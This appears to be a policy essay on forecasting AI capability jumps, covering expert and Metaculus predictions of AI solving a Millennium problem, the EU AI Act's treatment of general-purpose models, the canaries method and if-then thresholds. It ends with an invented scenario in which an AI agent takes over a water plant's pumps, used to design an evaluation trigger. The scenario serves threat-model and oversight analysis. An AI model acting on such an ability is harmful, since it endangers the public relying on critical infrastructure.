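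At the end of 2024 the signals were stronger than those before GPT-3, but they conflicted. In July two DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. In September OpenAI released o1, which showed that training a model to reason could greatly improve its mathematics. But in November Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers, and the best models solved only 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest problems for at least several years.

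The 2% understated what models could do. In an online discussion of the new benchmark among users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Poiroux pointed out that each model had only one attempt per problem and no worked examples, a relatively "cheap" way to test it (Rute and Poiroux, 2024). Six weeks later, on 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%. A panel that met in the autumn would have missed this result, and one that met in the last week of the year would have had little time to judge whether to believe it.

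### What people expected

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered the fourth round of a survey that, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, first ran in 2016. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey, rather than the roughly 29 years their median implied.

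A median of 2054 does not mean that the researchers thought 2026 impossible. If someone gives an event a 50% chance of happening within 29 years, and thinks it equally likely in every year until it happens, the chance that it happens in the first 21 months (1.75 years) is

1 − 0.5^(1.75/29) ≈ 4%

Most researchers presumably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, so their real figure for 2026 was probably lower.

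Other forecasters were less pessimistic, though their questions differed.

| Forecast | Made in | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (over 1,000) | December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| Metaculus (225 people) | December 2024 | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 40% |
| Metaculus (14 people) | January 2025 | AI solves one independently, with journal publication | Median December 2033; 39% before 2030 |
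| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves one or helps substantially | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | Probably 2025 | The same | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus (17 people) | June 2026 | As in January 2025 | Median December 2035; 27% before 2030 |

The 40% comes from the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. It looks like the most impressive forecast, but the question has no deadline. Mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 24 years, so a forecaster could expect AI to solve the next one, but not until the 2050s.

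The 14 people who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) did best on timing. Under the same assumption of an equal chance each year, their 39% chance before 2030 implies about 15% by September 2026, roughly four times the researchers' figure. Their question was also harder, because a journal can take years to check and publish a long proof. But a government in early 2025 would have had little reason to trust 14 volunteers rather than 1,000 AI researchers.

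The two forecasts from 2025 are not part of the test, because the people who made them had seen more evidence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports the experts' 60% for 2040, on a question that also counts substantial help from AI. Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off". He had expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, but there turned out to be hardly any. The best FrontierMath score reached 94% by September 2026, the month AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

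A clear warning had come a few months earlier, in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years, according to the Washington Post. Yet in June the median date on Metaculus was two years later than it had been in January 2025, and the probability for the years before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 27%. So few people answered that a couple of new participants or some old forecasts that were never updated could explain the change. Even so, a minister who consulted the site that summer would have concluded that there was plenty of time.

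Very few people publicly predicted what happened. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who did so in July 2025, after o3 but more than a year before the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". One accurate prediction is weak evidence of skill, but it shows that an informed person could already have taken the possibility seriously.

### What each method would have produced in 2024

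A horizon scan would have identified both the topic and the ability. Mathematicians keep lists of famous unsolved problems, so nobody had to imagine a new kind of skill, whereas with few-shot learning they did. Japan's twelfth Delphi survey supports this. Experts answered questions on about 836 topics between June and September 2024, according to the survey invitation, NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025) reports that one topic was AI that can form hypotheses, test them and prove them.

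But the panel did not treat it as urgent. The topic scored 72 for importance, while about a quarter of all AI topics in the surveys' history scored 80 or more. 小岩井 (2026) lists the five topics that respondents considered most important, which concern battery recycling, urban floods, river levees, cyber intrusions and weather forecasting. These are sensible priorities for Japan because they address more immediate needs than a proof about fluid equations. But a reader looking for the next capability jump would have had to go far down the list to find the right entry. If the panel had also sorted topics by period, as the bioengineering scans did, it would probably have put this one more than ten years away.

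An assessment would have explained why AI could not yet do research mathematics, and much of the explanation would have been correct. When Epoch AI interviewed mathematicians, Tao said AI was bad at learning from a failed approach and adjusting its strategy, partly because mathematicians "only publish our best proofs of our best theorems". A graduate student learns by trying bad ideas and hearing from an expert why they fail, and the published literature contains very little of that.

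Developers had already found a way to train models by trial and error, in which a model makes its own mistakes and a computer checks its answers. An assessor who overlooked this could easily have concluded that AI would need decades, because nobody was going to publish millions of failed proofs. Asking in which subjects a computer can check answers with little effort would have pointed the assessor to mathematics and programming. The information was public after o1 and would have supported a much earlier date than 2054, though hardly one as early as 2026.

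A scenario workshop could have included a famous proof in its most advanced future. Participants could have discussed who gets credit for a proof and how journals would cope with a flood of them. The workshop would have worked quite well as a rehearsal for this jump but been of little use as a forecast, since it would also have offered a future in which AI stalled.

### Signals that came to little

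In 2026, GPT-2 and the silver medal stand out because of what followed them. The remedy for this hindsight bias is to look for equally strong signals that did not lead to what people expected.

| Signal | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First AI programs, 1950s | Herbert Simon in 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| First machine translations, 1950s | Useful translation within a few years | In 1966 a US committee saw none "in immediate prospect" |
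| Profitable expert systems, 1980s | Japan's ten-year plan from 1981 to build intelligent computers | The plan ended without them |
| Self-driving test cars, 2010s | Stanford panel in 2016: "soon" commonplace | Limited to some cities ten years later |

Expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists, showed strong signs of commercial success in the 1980s. Muehlhauser's (2016) review of the history of AI forecasts quotes an estimate that one such program was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 more in development. GPT-2 had not earned anyone a comparable amount by the end of 2019. A panel that judged signals by commercial success would have backed expert systems and ignored language models.

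Expert opinion followed the same cycle. 岸本 and 富澤 searched all of Japan's surveys for topics that mention AI and found 14 in 1992, none in 2010, and 44 in the latest survey. The low came two years before a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the current boom. The number of AI topics seems to reflect how fashionable the field has recently been, which is a poor guide to what comes next.

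Self-driving cars are the most instructive comparison because the same experts overestimated how soon they would arrive. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel wrote that "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace" in the same document that treated every AI system as a separate, years-long project. Test cars were already driving on public roads in 2016, and large companies were spending heavily on them, so the panel's confidence in cars was more reasonable than confidence in few-shot learning would have been in 2019.

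Panels could have seen at the time that mistakes matter less in mathematics than in driving. A car that makes a serious mistake on one journey in a thousand is too dangerous to sell. But if a computer can check proofs, a system that finds a correct one on only one attempt in a thousand is still extremely valuable, because 3,000 independent attempts give it about a 95% chance of at least one success. For any promising signal, panels could ask how much harm a mistake would do and how easily somebody could catch it. That would have lowered expectations for cars and raised them for mathematics, but it would not have worked in every case. Machine translation took decades longer than its pioneers expected, even though readers can tolerate many mistakes in a translation.

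In cases like these, the best a panel can do is give a probability. Suppose a third of signals as strong as GPT-2 lead to a major jump within a few years. A panel that put the chance of a jump after GPT-2 at a third would have done its job well, and so would one that gave the same figure for self-driving cars, even though a critic could later call the first estimate too timid and the second a false alarm. None of the four exercises before GPT-3 attached a probability to any ability, so nobody can now tell whether a general language model was judged very unlikely or never considered.

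In a cleaner experiment, researchers could collect documents written before 2020 on 20 promising technologies, half of which later disappointed, and ask for the probability that each would succeed. Human judges would remember how most of them turned out, so the researchers could instead use a language model trained only on text from before 2020 to find out how much of the apparent warning in GPT-2 was hindsight.

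## Whether an early warning leads to action

After GPT-3 came out in June 2020, governments could see that one model could do many jobs. On 21 April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The proposal contained no rules for models of this kind. The Act's history shows how lawmakers responded to a capability jump that had already happened, which should be easier than acting on a prediction.

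### A law built on intended purpose

The Commission classified AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. Uses in immigration, education and critical infrastructure counted as high-risk and were subject to safety requirements. GPT-3 had no intended purpose, so it had no clear place in the scheme. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the approach to a Commission white paper of February 2020, four months before GPT-3 came out. They call this path dependence, meaning that an early choice shaped the law even after the technology had changed.

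Critics responded to the European Commission's proposed AI Act within four months. On 4 August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked the EU to take account of AI's "full (and future) risks" in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). According to the *Literature note on Future of Life*, one of the paper's examples was GPT-3, which had often linked Muslims with violence. Six days later Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, asked for broader powers to add new high-risk systems as uses of AI develop.

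The proposal then went to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments negotiate and a different country takes the chair every six months.

| Date | Step | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Outside the law, unless used in a high-risk application |
| May 2022 | French draft | Some duties, if the system may serve a high-risk use |
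| September 2022 | Czech draft | Commission to adapt the duties later |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Keeps the Czech approach |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for makers of foundation models |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2025 | Those rules start to apply | |

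The Slovenian draft lists question answering and translation among the things general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems can do, as quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The officials therefore knew about the technology and chose to leave it out, so a better description of GPT-3 would probably not have changed their minds. The dispute was largely about whether the obligations should fall on the company that makes a general model or the one that turns it into a product such as recruitment software. The French draft moved some of the obligations to the model's maker, for the sake of "a fair sharing of responsibilities", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

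### What ChatGPT changed

The Council was already drafting rules on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release. The French text came six months before the release. The Council's position came six days after it, in December 2022, but Agence Europe reported that the position's provision on general-purpose AI had already appeared in earlier Czech drafts. Boine and Rolnick's claim that European policymakers realised the gap after ChatGPT's release is therefore too strong.

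Those early rules were weak, however. According to *Council of EU*, the European Commission's summary of the December position, some high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems that became part of high-risk ones, but only after a later legal act specified how. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Parliament's June 2023 text as the first to take full account of the technology. General-purpose AI became one of the most controversial subjects in the final talks, which ended with a 36-hour session.

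The critics and the Council had put the subject on the agenda, but the release of ChatGPT probably led lawmakers to set firm duties instead of postponing the question. How much difference it made is uncertain because the Parliament, which adopted its position after the Council, might have gone further than the Council anyway. Comparing the amendments that members of the Parliament drafted before and after November 2022 would help to estimate ChatGPT's effect.

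Neither influence was foresight in the strict sense. The warnings of August 2021 concerned a model that was already 14 months old, and the rules began to apply four years after the warnings. Some enforcement arrangements were still unsettled in April 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) was then negotiating how to divide supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the Commission, when one company makes both the model and the system built on it. Governments confirmed a compromise on the wider package of changes that May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

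The case suggests that a usable warning identifies the ability, includes evidence anyone can check, and specifies who should do what. An official in 2021 could not have drafted a rule from "AI may become more general." A better warning would have been that companies already sold access to models with no single purpose, that a law based on purpose would miss them, and that the maker should therefore have to test the model and pass the results to its customers. This warning would have needed no date, since the ability already existed. A warning about a future ability also needs a probability and a deadline, or ministers will reasonably deal with something more pressing first.

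### How governments use foresight now

Governments do a lot of horizon scanning. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. Fraunhofer ISI, which produced *Scan of scans*, contributed a synthesis of 64 openly available exercises. The OECD highlights advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, among others. It also reports that organisers find early signals hard to interpret, and calls for robust standards.

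The OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, a survey of 167 practitioners conducted with the World Economic Forum, found that most use AI to scan for signals, and many say it saves them a lot of time. But the officials who ignored GPT-3 in 2021 already had enough signals. More scanning helps only if someone is responsible for responding, and counting foresight exercises doesn't show whether anyone did. An auditor could check by picking a few issues from each of the 129 scans and looking for a budget, rule or test that followed.

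In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked experts what Europe's rules for AI would need in order to last. They used a policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreement rather than produce consensus. In 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-nine took part, with 22 answering the first round and 19 the second. Participants rated statements on five-point scales, either for likelihood and desirability or for importance, and could explain their answers.

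| Statement or measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up within ten years | 81% likely or very likely |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 9% likely; 48% desirable or very desirable |
| Strong global institutions or treaties on AI will exist by 2030 | 28% likely or very likely; 86% desirable or very desirable |
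| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 84% somewhat or very important |
| Updating the Act through secondary legislation | 78% somewhat or very important |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 50% somewhat or very important |

Ojanen and colleagues use the term "desirability-probability gap" for the difference between what experts want and what they expect. They conclude that how well a law lasts depends more on money and commitment for enforcement than on clever drafting. Some respondents also wanted the AI Office to have a mandate for foresight and horizon scanning.

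The group was so small that one person's answer moves most of the percentages by about five points. Only three of the 41 responses came from industry, and regulators are likely to think they need more money. The organisers also let new people join in the second round and did not show them the full results of the first, so participants had less chance to correct one another than in an ordinary Delphi. Still, the conclusion about enforcement fits the Act's history, because lawmakers agreed on rules for general-purpose models well before they settled who would supervise the systems built on them.

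The study's timing illustrates the problem it describes. Ojanen and colleagues collected the answers in mid-2024 and published the study in December 2025, and OpenAI released both o1 and o3 in between.

### Milestones as canaries

Whittlestone, who had asked the Commission for more flexible rules, had already proposed a way to make expert panels more useful. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggest watching for milestones on which many later abilities depend. Coal miners once used canaries in a similar way, because the birds reacted to bad air before people did. The method has three steps:

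1. Experts list milestones on the way to a chosen event. The organisers ask each expert about familiar things, such as the limits of the methods a researcher uses every day, and turn the limits into milestones.
2. The experts draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B possible.
3. They pick out the canaries. These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, and bottlenecks that block the only route to something important.

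Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with election manipulation. The organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back. They might say that voters stop talking to automated accounts once they notice they aren't talking to a person. Language experts would then map the skills a more convincing program needs, and might choose one of them, such as recognising a writer's mood, as a canary.

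In a second illustration, 25 experts had named the main obstacles to AI that matches an average adult on the mental skills that most jobs require. Cremer and Whittlestone mapped these obstacles themselves and found three candidate warning signs: flexible memory, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions, and the ability to represent the parts of an input separately so that a system can recombine them. They thought this last ability would underlie grammar and mathematical reasoning.

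Models have since mastered grammar and solved open mathematical problems, but the third canary had no test attached, so nobody can say on what day it was met and a regulator could not have acted on it. The map still helps evaluators decide where to look, which a long unranked list of topics doesn't do.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge other weaknesses in their method. Somebody has to choose the event before the mapping starts, so the method can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. A good map might also speed up research by showing developers what to work on. And the method assumes some delay between a canary and the abilities that depend on it, but both may appear in a single training run. Cremer and Whittlestone would accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. That is sensible when a warning leads only to a closer look, but a ban prompted by a false alarm would do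 harm.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. To address this "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Xavier proposes that public bodies monitor what models can do and write "if-then" rules, which would automatically trigger stricter access controls or an independent review when a model shows a certain ability. Officials would then debate how much evidence is enough before they know which company a rule will hurt. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and notes that the voluntary versions in companies' safety policies differ in scope and are hard to enforce. A company can also change its policy, as OpenAI did when it dropped its rating for persuasion.

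The AI Act contains a legal trigger of this sort, though it measures effort instead of ability. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would cross the line:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

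The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the training compute threshold, and must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Compute is a useful trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But Xavier warns that a trigger based only on training scale misses gains from later training. A threshold based on test results would catch those gains, but the warning would come later.

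### From a signal to a duty

An invented example shows how the methods combine. In January, a panel of security specialists and water engineers names an ability, "an AI agent that takes control of a typical water plant's pumps over the internet without human help". The panel maps four stages, from entering the office network to changing the pumps' settings unnoticed, and marks the third, understanding unfamiliar equipment, as the bottleneck. The panel could miss the ability if nobody proposes it or if members vote it out as far-fetched. It could also misidentify the bottleneck.

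By July evaluators have built a replica of a plant. They write down the tools a model gets, its budget and what counts as cheating, and they give every model 20 attempts. These details can determine whether a model triggers a duty. If a duty had applied at 90% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered it in the adapted setup but not in the standard one.

Forecasters might use older models' scores on a test to estimate a 50% chance that a model will pass it within two years. They may underestimate the pace of progress, as most forecasters have, but the slowest defences, such as replacing a plant's control systems, take too long to start only after a model passes.

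The law sets the trigger at five successes in 20 attempts. Because 20 is a small number, luck plays a part.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of triggering the duty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 40% | 95% |

A model with a true success rate of 25% goes undetected in about two out of five tests. If evaluators test 30 models a year, each with a true success rate of 10%, there is a 73% chance of at least one false alarm. More attempts per model would reduce both errors, but each attempt takes time and money.

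Once a model passes, its developer must tell the regulator within two days and delay general release until independent testers have checked the safeguards. Water companies must disconnect remote access to their controls within 60 days. Open models might catch up one to three months after the AI Security Institute's recent test, so the 60-day deadline could be soon enough or up to a month late.

All of this depends on evaluators being able to test the model before its release. One respondent told Ojanen and colleagues that developers in Britain "don't provide early access for testing, despite committing to do so". That is one person's account from 2024, and the AI Security Institute has since tested several leading models, but a promise is a weak basis for a legal trigger. The AI Act also leaves a gap. According to Gstrein and colleagues, it concerns systems that companies put on the market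 or into service, and its definition of general-purpose models excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping. A company's model could therefore pass the water test months before any duty applied.

The other obstacle is that legislation is slow. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took 51 months from the Commission's proposal to the day they applied. If the ability arrives on the forecasters' median date, 30 months after the panel named it, a new law on the same schedule would come 21 months late. The duty therefore has to be in law already, with officials free to add a test or move the threshold. The Act lets the Commission adjust its compute threshold through the kind of secondary legislation that Ojanen's respondents rated highly. A standing duty is even more important for signals from inside the model during training, which might arrive only days before the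 ability.

The procedure is only as good as its weakest steps. If the naming, the test, the access, the trigger and the enforcement each work four times out of five, independently of one another, the whole chain works

0.8⁵ = 33%

of the time. Guaranteed access would raise that to 41%. A second route to the same duty, such as a confirmed report of an attack, would help when the first one breaks down.

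Ministers may also prefer not to act, especially if the developer is a large employer or a rival country's companies face no such rule. A threshold can't remove that choice, but the law can require any minister who waives the duty to act to publish the test result and their reasons within a week.
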